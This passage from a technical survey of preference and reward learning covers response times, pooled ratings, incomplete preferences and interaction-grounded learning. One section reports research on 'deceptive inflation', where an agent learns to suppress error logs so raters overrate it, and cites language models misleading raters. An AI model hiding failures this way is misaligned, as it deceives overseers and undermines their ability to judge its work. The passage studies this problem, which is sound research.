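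The learned utilities therefore depend on how often the designers ask about each pair. If the three pairs in the circle appear equally often, the learner gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ the same utility. If $a$–$b$ and $b$–$c$ each appear ten times as often as $c$–$a$, the learner ranks $a$ first and $c$ last. It then predicts that people choose $a$ over $c$ 78% of the time, although they do so only 30% of the time. If the designers had asked mostly about $b$–$c$ and $c$–$a$, the learner would have ranked $b$ first and $a$ last, even though people's preferences were the same.

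A perfect fit can also have nothing to do with a person's utility. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right for any dataset in which, for each prompt, one source supplies the preferred answers and another independently supplies the rejected ones. The score of an answer is then

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources produce it. If the "good" source produces an answer 40% of the time and the "bad" source 10%, its score is 1.39. The learner has correctly recovered how the designers built the dataset, but whether that matches what people want depends on how they chose the sources.

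### Noise that differs between pairs

Even a model with an unknown link function usually assumes that the same function applies to every pair. Suppose people compare two recipes whose utilities differ by 1. With $\beta=1$, they pick the better recipe 73% of the time. They also compare two explanations of a tax rule whose utilities differ by 2, but these are harder to judge, so $\beta$ is only 0.25 and they pick the better one 62% of the time. Any learner that assumes a shared link will infer that the gap between the recipes is larger. Maximum score tolerates this difference in noise, but only because it does not estimate the size of the gaps.

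This assumption has changed conclusions in practice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman's study of risky choices. When the analysis assumed equal noise in all choices, the data favoured alternatives to the standard theory that people maximise expected utility, but no alternative improved on that theory once the noise was allowed to vary.

A shared link also rules out the lopsided noise in the doughnut example. If the same curve applies whichever food comes first, the rates for "doughnut over salad" and "salad over doughnut" can add up to 100% only if the curve is symmetric. Kallus's theory allows an asymmetric curve, which could arise if people favour whichever answer they see second, but not an asymmetry specific to one food.

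Temptation has the same effect as lopsided noise, because it consistently pulls the commuter towards one food. If they prefer salad but usually give in, then maximum score, Kallus's three estimators and Sign-SZPO would all treat their choices as evidence that they prefer doughnuts.

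## Using response times to recover preferences

People answer easy questions faster than hard ones. Psychologists find this both for questions with a correct answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as which of two colours someone prefers. A question of taste is easy when someone likes one option much more than the other, so the time they take to choose is a clue to how strong their preference is.

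In a 2018 working paper, published in 2021, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times in place of assumptions about noise. They keep the random-utility model, in which people act on a felt difference in utility that varies around the true difference. They add the assumption that people choose faster when the felt difference is larger, but the learner doesn't need to know how much faster.

### A test that works for any noise

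Suppose someone chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $p$. Let $F_x(t)$ be the share of their choices of $x$ that take at most $t$ seconds, and $F_y(t)$ the same share for $y$. The first theorem is that the average utility of $x$ is at least as high as that of $y$ if

$$F_y(t)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t)\qquad\text{for all } t\ge 0.$$

After we multiply both sides by $1-p$, the inequality means that, for any deadline we set, the person has chosen $x$ by then at least as often as $y$.

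Choices that beat a given deadline are those where the felt difference $v$ exceeded some size $s$. If the condition holds at every deadline, then differences larger than $s$ favour $x$ at least as often as they favour $y$, for every $s$. The average difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\int_0^\infty\big[P(v>s)-P(v<-s)\big]\,ds,$$

so if the bracket is never negative, the average isn't either. The argument never uses the particular size that goes with each deadline.

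Take the commuter for whom doughnuts feel better by 1 on 70% of evenings and salad feels better by 4 on the rest, so that salad is better by 0.5 on average. Suppose a choice takes 8 seconds divided by the felt difference. The commuter then takes 8 seconds to choose a doughnut and 2 seconds to choose salad. With a deadline of 3 seconds, they have only ever chosen salad, so the test does not favour doughnuts. With a deadline of 8 seconds, they have chosen doughnuts more often, so it does not favour salad either. (Strictly, the theorem requires a distribution without gaps, so there would have to be a few evenings with feelings in between.)

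The learner cannot do better without knowing more about how response speed relates to strength of preference. The commuter's quick choices of salad show that the preference is stronger on those evenings, but not how much stronger. If salad were better by only 1.5 on those evenings, doughnuts would be better by 0.25 on average, and the response times could still be the same if speed depended on strength of preference in a different way.

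The deadline test never favours the option that someone chooses less often, because the condition reduces to $p\ge 1/2$ when the deadline is long enough. Combined with transitivity, though, the test can still show that the less often chosen option is better. Suppose people mostly choose $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$. If the test confirms the first two preferences, $a$ must be better than $c$, even though people mostly choose $c$ over $a$.

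### Options that nobody has compared

The second theorem assumes symmetric noise and uses response times to rank options that nobody has compared directly, even when some pairs are noisier than others.

Suppose the commuter usually chooses salad over going home, and doughnuts over going home, but has never chosen between the two foods. For each food, let $p$ be the rate at which they choose it over going home, and find the time within which the fastest fraction $(1-p)/p$ of those choices are made. The commuter prefers the food with the shorter time.

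This works because felt differences are distributed symmetrically around their average. If a food is better than going home by $d$ on average, a felt difference above $2d$ is as likely as one below zero, which has probability $1-p$. Differences above $2d$ produce the fastest choices of the food, and these make up $(1-p)/p$ of all choices of it. The response time at that percentile therefore corresponds to a difference of $2d$, so a shorter time means a larger $d$.

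In the table below, a choice again takes 8 seconds divided by the felt difference. On average, salad is better than going home by 2, and a doughnut is better than going home by 1. The felt differences are spread evenly around these averages.

| Compared with going home | How often chosen | Percentile to use | Time at that percentile | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 67% | 50th | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
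| Doughnut, with little noise | 90% | 11th | 4.0 s | 7.1 s |
| Doughnut, with much noise | 55% | 82nd | 4.0 s | 1.5 s |

The percentile rule ranks salad first however noisy the doughnut choices are. When those choices have little noise, a learner that assumes a shared link function wrongly ranks doughnuts first, because 90% is more than 67%. When they are very noisy, a learner that compares median response times makes the same mistake.

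The third theorem does assume a shared link function, though not its shape, and predicts exact choice rates. In an earlier example, people chose $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ 73.1% of the time each, and the predicted rate for $a$ over $c$ ranged from 88.1% with a logistic link to 96.2% with a linear one. With response times, the learner can work out the rate in two steps:

1. Find the time $T$ that goes with the average gap between $b$ and $c$. This is the $1/(2p)$ percentile, here the 68th, of the times people take to choose $b$ over $c$.
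2. Find what share of the choices of $b$ over $a$ are faster than $T$. On those occasions, $b$ felt better than $a$ by more than the average gap between $b$ and $c$. Since the noise is the same in every pair, people would choose $c$ over $a$ equally often.

People choose $b$ over $a$ 26.9% of the time. If 44% of those choices are faster than $T$, the predicted rate of choosing $a$ over $c$ is $1-0.269\times0.44$, or 88%. If only 14% are faster, it is 96%.

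### Data that always give a verdict

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and symmetric noise, the deadline test recovers every preference, even though its condition must hold at every deadline. An analyst who believes in a logistic or probit link therefore loses nothing by using the test. The result also holds if response times vary for reasons unrelated to the choice, as long as felt differences of every size are possible.

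The test also recovers every preference from data generated by the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard psychological model of choices between two options. In this model, evidence builds up as a random walk whose average speed, the *drift*, depends on the difference in utility $u$ between the options. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier, at $+a$ for one option and $-a$ for the other. More cautious people have a higher $a$, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes. If the drift equals $u$, the choice probabilities are those of the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=2a$. With fixed barriers, the response times have the same distribution whichever option the person picks, so the test reduces to checking which option they pick more often. The test also works if the barriers move closer together over time, as they would for someone who needs less evidence the longer they think.

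### When speed does not follow preference

The test replaces assumptions about noise with an assumption about response speed, which is also part of the feedback mapping. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their model can fit any choice rates and response times for a single pair, so data on one pair cannot be used to check this assumption.

Distraction doesn't undermine the deadline test when the noise in utility is symmetric, but it can hide lopsided noise. If the commuter's phone interrupts them so often that doughnuts and salad take equally long to choose, the condition holds for doughnuts and the test gives the wrong answer. Reading time delays both choices in a pair equally, so the deadline test still works. But the percentile rule compares times across pairs, so it will underrate a food with a long description.

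Habits and impulses can make someone choose an option faster regardless of its utility. Suppose the tempted commuter grabs a doughnut within a second on four evenings out of five, and walks on to the salad bar on the fifth only after a struggle. The test then supports the conclusion that they prefer doughnuts. It supports the same conclusion about the misinformed commuter if they buy doughnuts quickly because they think there is nothing to decide.

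Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, found that the link between response speed and strength of preference varied considerably across 14 datasets, which covered 199,157 choices about gambles by 1,388 people. The drift-diffusion model fitted poorly when people accepted or rejected a gamble or chose between simple ones, and satisfactorily when they chose between two gambles that each had several non-zero outcomes. Even where it fitted the response times badly, it inferred preferences close to those inferred from the choices alone.

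The percentile rule has predicted new choices well. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) tested a version of it on two datasets in which people faced the same gambles repeatedly. The rule correctly predicted 76% and 72% of choices between pairs that the learner had not seen, compared with 60% and 59% for the best standard methods, which assume formulas for the utility and the noise. Response times may not explain all of this gain, because the rule also assumes no formula for utility, and some of its predictions follow from majority choices alone. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed a shared link function to predict choice frequencies, the advantage disappeared.

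### Response times in reward learning

Machine-learning researchers usually assume the drift-diffusion model, because it gives a simple formula for the utility gap. If $c$ is $+1$ for one option and $-1$ for the other, and $t$ is the decision time without the time spent reading, then

$$\frac{u}{a}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this ratio in a learner that chooses which pairs to ask a person about and must name the person's favourite option after a fixed amount of their time. They find that response times help most when preferences are strong. With $a=1$, people pick the better option 99.8% of the time if the gap is 3 and 99.97% of the time if it is 4. Choices alone therefore barely distinguish the two gaps, but the average decision time is a quarter shorter for the larger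 one.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the reward if the learner uses only choices, but polynomially if it also uses response times. In the simplest case of their formulas, with one pair and $a=1$, a learner without response times needs 1.8 times as many answers for the same accuracy when the gap is 1. This ratio rises to 34 when the gap is 3 and about 1,100 when it is 5.

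Both groups tested their methods on simulated answers. Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices, then generated new answers from the fitted models. Adding response times reduced the learner's mistakes in all three. Sawarni and colleagues simulated choices and times for pairs of AI-generated images, using an existing model of image preferences as the true reward, and also found that response times reduced errors. But the simulated people behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so these experiments are weak evidence about real response times.

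Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, studied people's real choices between money now and more money later. They trained a model on 100 choices by each person and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, lower than without response times. Including response times also raised the estimated discount factors, so people appeared more patient than their choices alone suggested.

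Results for chatbot training are less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each person's comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. This assumes only that each person answers faster when their preference is stronger, so it does not matter if some people are slower than others. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry learner. But response times were not a useful signal on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were longer because workers also had to rate and justify their preferences. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better signal, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

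The ratio formula does not protect against lopsided noise, because its result always has the same sign as the majority choice. For the commuter who takes 8 seconds to choose doughnuts and 2 to choose salad, the result is $0.4/6.2$, or 0.06 in favour of doughnuts.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by letting the drift differ from one answer to the next. They consider anonymous people who each answer once, but the mathematics also fits one commuter whose feelings change between evenings. They derive a weight $w(t)$ for each response time such that the average of $c\,w(t)$ equals the average drift, whatever the distribution of drifts. If the commuter's drift each evening equals the felt difference, the estimate approaches $-0.5$ with enough data, and the learner correctly chooses salad. The method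 can settle this case, which the deadline test could not, because it assumes an exact relation between speed and utility. It also assumes that every answer has the same barrier, which it estimates from the response times.

In their simulations, the error of a Bradley-Terry learner stopped falling beyond a certain amount of data, while the error of the new method kept falling. They also tested both methods on 13,793 choices between money now and money later, made by 98 people. On a scale where 1 means the estimated preferences perfectly match the average person's, the new method scored about 0.998 and the Bradley-Terry learner about 0.993. The gain is small, and the average they treated as correct came from Bradley-Terry models of each person's choices.

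*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model to study how a learner can adapt to a new type of person from a few examples, without further training. It proves that choices alone are not always enough for the learner to adapt, and that adding response times makes adaptation possible. The proof assumes that several people of the same type, with identical rewards, answer each question.

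## Labels from people who see only part of the outcome or who differ

Response times can show how strongly someone prefers one answer to another, but not whether they knew what each answer involved. People who rate chatbots and software agents often see only part of what the system did. Developers usually pool ratings from many people with different tastes and instructions, and often make raters pick a winner even when they can't rank the two options. The usual training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), fits a Bradley-Terry reward model as if all the ratings came from one person who had seen everything and could rank every option.

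### Rating what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, instead of the full trajectory $\tau$. Write $G(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory and $B(\tau\mid o)$ for the probability that the rater gives to $\tau$ after seeing $o$. The rater judges each observation by the reward they expect lies behind it,

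$$\hat G(o)=\sum_{\tau}B(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau),$$

and compares two observations as in the Bradley-Terry model, with $\hat G$ as the utility.

The standard learner treats these answers as comparisons of the trajectories. If a given trajectory always produces the same observation, the learner learns $\hat G$ instead of $G$, up to an added constant. It then trains the agent to do whatever looks best to the rater.

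In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. Suppose the rater values a hidden failure 1 lower than a visible one. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

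If the rater thinks these two explanations are equally likely, a log that doesn't mention CUDA seems to be worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$. An openly logged failure is worth −4, so hiding the failure looks better to the rater, although a hidden failure is really worth −5. The table gives the average value of each action in two situations.

| Action after installing the drivers | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, rater 50% suspicious | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, rater 90% suspicious |
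|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the agent should install CUDA openly. But training favours hiding the errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. More suspicion doesn't always help, though. If the chance of success is 10%, the agent should stop after the drivers, but a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure treats stopping as a probable cover-up. The agent then learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the log will show what happened.

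Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*. The agent looks better than the best policy would, and the rater overestimates it more on average. They call the second *overjustification*, where the agent gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. They prove that if observations are deterministic and training replaces the best policy with a worse one that looks better, at least one of these failures must occur. This is because a policy's apparent value is its true value plus the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so a worse policy that looks better must have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate than the best policy.

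The gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and updated their beliefs perfectly, but Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes two real cases of the problem. In an early experiment, some people who watched videos of a simulated robot hand gave it positive feedback for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. In work by Wen and colleagues, language models misled people who had little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

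### What remains ambiguous when the rater's beliefs are known

A learner that knows $B$ can look for rewards that explain what the rater thought they saw. Lang and colleagues prove that the ratings then determine $G$ up to an added constant and any change that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation. (The change must also be one that some reward function over states could produce.)

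In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the true total is 11 in both cases. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, totals of 21 with suppression and 1 without it would lead to the same ratings, because they also average 11. A learner that infers those totals will train the agent to suppress errors, even though its model of the rater is perfect.

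In four simulated tests, the standard learner never found the best action, while a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine the reward. They also prove that when the ratings do determine it, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred totals. The learner can therefore tolerate errors in this part of the mapping better than errors in the discount factor.

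Still, nobody who reads a log forms a probability for every possible sequence of commands. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of a few features that people care about. If $\lambda_i(\tau)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in a trajectory, $\epsilon_i(o)$ is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $w_i$ is how much they value it, then

$$G(\tau)=\sum_i\lambda_i(\tau)\,w_i,\qquad \hat G(o)=\sum_i\epsilon_i(o)\,w_i.$$

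The learner knows $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ and has to infer $w$. In their main analysis, the rater reports $\hat G(o)$ as a number.

One of their examples is a rater who scores blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one. Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a vulnerability −5, and the learner already knows the value of valid code from the other blocks. The rater gives the vulnerable block a 2. A learner that assumes the rater saw everything concludes that vulnerabilities are harmless, while one that knows the rater missed the vulnerability concludes only that the ratings contain no information about vulnerabilities, whose value could be anything.

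One more valid block resolves this if it contains a vulnerability that the rater notices. The rater gives it −3, and the second learner infers the correct value of −5 for a vulnerability, which it can also apply to the block that the rater misjudged. The first learner now has two blocks with the same features but scores of 2 and −3. If it fits their average of −0.5, it estimates that a vulnerability lowers the score by only 2.5.

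Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Ratings determine the reward of every trajectory if each trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed they saw. Raters can therefore make mistakes, as long as the learner knows about the mistakes and the raters' beliefs vary enough.

The learner doesn't need the exact belief model either. It can use a broader model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of rewards and ratings that the true model allows. If the ratings leave no ambiguity under the broader model, the inferred rewards are correct. But a broader model may leave more ambiguity than the true one, and never leaves less. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, and leave testing the idea to future work. I think the hardest part would be predicting what people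 overlook, since a model that detects every vulnerability may be poor at predicting which ones a tired reviewer would miss.

A rater who approves a silent log may not mind a failed installation, or may not suspect one. To find out which, developers could also ask what the rater thinks happened, or show them the full record and ask for a new rating. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive ratings based on full records with many cheap ones, or letting raters question the agent, though questioning requires a way to get truthful answers from it. Reducing $\beta$ for suspect labels, as Horter and colleagues do, would not be enough if every rater saw the same misleading log.

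### Pooled ratings and the Borda count

Even raters who see everything may disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but that the learner doesn't receive as input. It could be the rater's identity, their mood or the instructions they were following. If $u(a,z)$ is the utility of option $a$ in context $z$, the learner sees only how often $a$ beats $b$ across all contexts:

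$$p(a,b)=P_z\big(u(a,z)>u(b,z)\big),$$

with ties counted as half a win.

They prove that a Bradley-Terry learner with unlimited data on evenly sampled pairs ranks the options by their *Borda count*,

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of options and $p(a,a)=1/2$. This is a rescaled version of a voting rule that gives each candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below them. The result follows from how the model fits the data. It adjusts the utilities until each option's predicted average win rate matches the observed one, and a higher utility always means a higher predicted win rate.

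Their example of how this can go wrong has three groups of people. I have recast them as colleagues who must share one dish for lunch.

| Dish | Utility for 60% of people | Utility for 30% | Utility for 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Pasta | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Soup | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Curry has more than twice the average utility of pasta, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other dishes. But pasta beats soup 90% of the time, which gives pasta a higher Borda count than curry, so the learner ranks pasta first. The fitted model predicts that people choose curry over pasta only 46% of the time. The Borda rule can reject an option that beats every other one head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists this among the rule's known weaknesses.

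The ranking also depends on which other dishes are included. Without soup, the learner would rank curry first. The result by Pukdee and colleagues implies that curry would also come first with all three dishes if the designers asked about curry and pasta ten times as often as about the other pairs. The survey cites a related point by Dai and Fleisig that a chatbot, unlike an election with its fixed list of candidates, has a vast range of possible answers and changes as developers collect data.

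The Borda count ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the average percentile at which people place an option among all the options. Someone who values curry at 10 and pasta at 3 therefore has no more influence than someone who values them at 4 and 3. In their example of a college-admissions chatbot, most users come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

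Whether this is a flaw depends on a moral judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. We also can't tell from people's choices whether one person's 10 means the same as another's, so adding up utilities across people requires a normative assumption.

Pooling can also give raters a reason to lie, a well-known problem with the Borda rule. If the 60% who love curry say they prefer soup to pasta, pasta's count falls to 0.40, soup's rises to 0.53, and curry wins with 0.57. A single rater has no such reason if the learner aims only to serve that rater.

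Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learner ranks options by average utility if the variation caused by hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every option, and the noise meets a mild condition. But in general, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Suppose half of users gain 3 from a new feature and the rest lose 1, for an average gain of 1. If instead half gain 1 and the rest lose 3, the average is a loss of 1. Half of the votes favor the feature in both cases, so a learner can't tell from the votes whether users gain or lose on average.

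### Learning how much the ratings disagree

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which estimates a range of utilities for each option. One version gives each option a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

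where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten fixed utility levels. A large spread suggests that something hidden affects how people rate that option.

They tested both versions on comparisons of chatbot answers, some judged by which answer was more helpful and the rest by which was less harmful. They used a language model to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the learner couldn't guess the standard from the prompt. In the first version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden standard without access to it.

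The next test used 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The cautious models in the table score each answer by the bottom 1% of its estimated range instead of the mean.

| Reward model | How often it preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
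| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models did worse than the standard one when scored by the mean, so estimating a range did not help by itself. The improvement came from caution, which works here because a harmful answer scores well by one standard and badly by the other. But people don't always want caution when utilities are averaged. In the lunch example, caution applied to the true utilities would choose soup, the dish with the lowest average. The estimated ranges also can't distinguish the two cases in the example of the new feature, because both produce the same data.

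More information about the raters can separate some of these explanations. If 73% of answers favour one option, everyone may prefer it slightly and answer noisily, or 73% of people may always choose it and 27% never. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two, because individuals will often change their answers only in the first case. Recording each rater's identity and instructions lets the learner fit each group separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people report utilities as numbers, ordinary regression recovers the average, but this only helps if everyone uses the same scale.

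### Options that one person cannot rank

The conflicting standards may also belong to one person. Suppose the commuter judges food by health and taste, with no fixed trade-off between them. Salad scores 8 for health and 3 for taste, while a doughnut scores 2 and 9, so neither is better overall. If the commuter has to choose, they may give health a weight between 0 and 1 that varies from evening to evening. If all weights are equally likely, they will choose salad half the time.

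A Bradley-Terry learner will conclude that the two foods are equally good and that the commuter answers noisily. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that anyone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational in this way, because they may reverse their choice when asked again. In their model, if an assistant is certain of a noisy person's utility, letting that person decide is never its best option, since they might choose by mistake. An assistant that mistakes an unresolved conflict for noise may therefore overrule someone who has made no error.

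Comparisons with a slightly better option can reveal the difference. Suppose a new dressing raises the salad's scores to 8.5 and 3.5. The commuter always prefers the new salad to the old one, but chooses it over the doughnut only 54% of the time. If the old salad and the doughnut had equal utility, and the noise were the same in every pair, the new salad would beat both equally often. This test can't rule out noise that differs between pairs, because the commuter might find two salads much easier to compare than a salad and a doughnut.

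Letting people answer "both" provides clearer evidence. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this answer. Someone with a single utility may be unable to detect a difference smaller than some limit, while someone with several utilities may see that each option is better in a different way. With a single utility, two noticeable improvements in a row to one option must break the tie, because together they exceed twice the limit. With several utilities, the tie can remain. For example, a salad that improves from 8 and 3 to 8.5 and 3.5, and then to 9 and 4, still tastes worse than the doughnut, so the commuter will still answer "both".

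Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utilities who keeps any option that no alternative beats on both. Their learner knew that there were two utilities, and from 100 such choices among 60 options it recovered the shape of each, but only up to changes that preserve the order of the options, so the sizes of the gaps remained unknown. In one choice, the simulated person kept both an option with utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 and one with 9.1 and 8.88. Most people would probably give up 0.37 of one utility to gain 5.83 of the other, but the simulated person would keep both options whether the sacrifice was tiny or huge. An assistant ordering one meal for the commuter would still need to find out how much taste the commuter would give up for better health.

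## Learning from signals whose meaning is not given

A learner can at least see which option a person chose when the feedback is a purchase or a rating, but it may not be able to when the feedback is a nod, a grimace, a click or a pattern of brain activity. The learner then has to work out which signals mean it did well while it is still finding out what the person wants.

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) formalized this problem in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*. In each round the learner sees a *context* $x$, takes one of $K$ actions and receives a *feedback vector* $y$, a list of numbers such as image pixels or electrode readings. The action also produces a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, which the learner never sees. The learner has to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest success rate $V(\pi)$. Possible applications include a smart speaker that learns how its owner expresses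 annoyance, and a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals.

### When the signal repeats what the learner already knows

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem has no general solution, using a case in which the feedback is just the context and the action. Suppose an assistant serves the commuter dinner each evening, and the commuter responds by naming the dish and the weather. One commuter wants soup when it rains and salad when it is dry, while another wants the opposite. Both say "soup, rain" after soup on a rainy evening. A perfect *decoder*, a rule that turns signals into rewards, exists for each commuter, but the data do not show which decoder belongs to which commuter, so any method that serves one of them well will serve the other badly.

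Even a more expressive commuter can leave the learner with two opposite interpretations. If the commuter hums after some dinners and taps the table after others, either sound could mean success. This is the same ambiguity between $R$ and $-R$, but with the decoder in place of the planner.

### How rare success reveals which signal is which

Xie, Langford and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **Information:** the signal carries information about the reward.
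- **Independence:** the signal depends on the context and the action only through the reward.
- **Rare success:** random actions usually fail.

Suppose there are four possible dinners, and exactly one is right each evening. The commuter hums after 95% of the right dinners and 60% of the wrong ones, and otherwise taps the table.

| How the assistant chooses | Right dinner | Hums | Taps |
|---|---|---|---|
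| Always right | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| At random | 25% | 69% | 31% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The learner cannot see the "right dinner" column, but it can see how its choices change the sounds. Compared with choosing at random, one policy raises the share of hums by 26 percentage points, while no policy raises the share of taps by more than 9. A random choice is right only a quarter of the time, so there is much more room to do better than to do worse. Hums, which the learner can make much more common, must therefore be the sign of success. Choosing the rarer sound as the sign of success would give the wrong answer, because hums are more common than taps under random choice.

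If there were only two dinners, each right half of the time, both gains would be 17.5 points and the learner could not tell the sounds apart. Adding an option that nobody wants, such as an empty plate, would make the gains unequal.

In symbols, a decoder $\psi(y)$ gives each signal a number between 0 and 1, and $V(\pi,\psi)$ is the average of that number under policy $\pi$. The learner looks for the policy and decoder that do best relative to a policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ that it knows to be poor, usually random choice:

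$$V(\pi,\psi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)=\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid r=0]\big).$$

Without the subtraction, the learner could get a perfect score by decoding every signal as success. The independence assumption makes the last bracket the same for every policy, so the decoder's mistakes cannot favour one policy over another. Pairing a policy that fails on purpose with a decoder that reads the signals backwards also gives a positive product, because both brackets are negative. In the dinner example, the correct pair scores $0.75\times0.35=0.26$ and the backwards pair scores $0.25\times0.35=0.09$.

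The assumption that success is rare is a normative assumption. Someone who likes three of the four dinners each evening and hums most reliably at the one they dislike would produce exactly the same data as someone who likes only one and hums most reliably at it.

"Success" here also means whatever the signal responds to. This helps with the misinformed commuter, who will hum at a salad on the table even if they think the salad bar has closed, but not with the tempted commuter, who may hum at a doughnut they later regret.

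### The algorithm and its first test

The algorithm, E2G (short for Explore-Exploit Ground learning), repeats three steps:

1. Take one random action, and record the context, the action and the signal.
2. Using all the random actions so far, find the policy and decoder that maximise the average of $K\,\pi(a\mid x)\,\psi(y)-\psi(y)$. The factor $K$ is there because a random action matches a given policy only one time in $K$.
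3. Follow that policy for some number of rounds, which is zero at first and grows as the data accumulate.

The initial period of pure exploration can be long. Xie and colleagues set it at $2K^2/\eta^2$ random actions, where $\eta$ is the margin by which the correct pair's score exceeds the success rate of random choice. If the commuter hummed after every right dinner and never after a wrong one, $\eta$ would be 0.5 and the assistant would need 128 random dinners. With the unreliable hums in the table, $\eta$ is only 0.0125 and the assistant would need 204,800. The guarantee requires this many, but Xie and colleagues also describe a way to decide from the data when to stop exploring. After the exploration period, the total loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $T^{2/3}$, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

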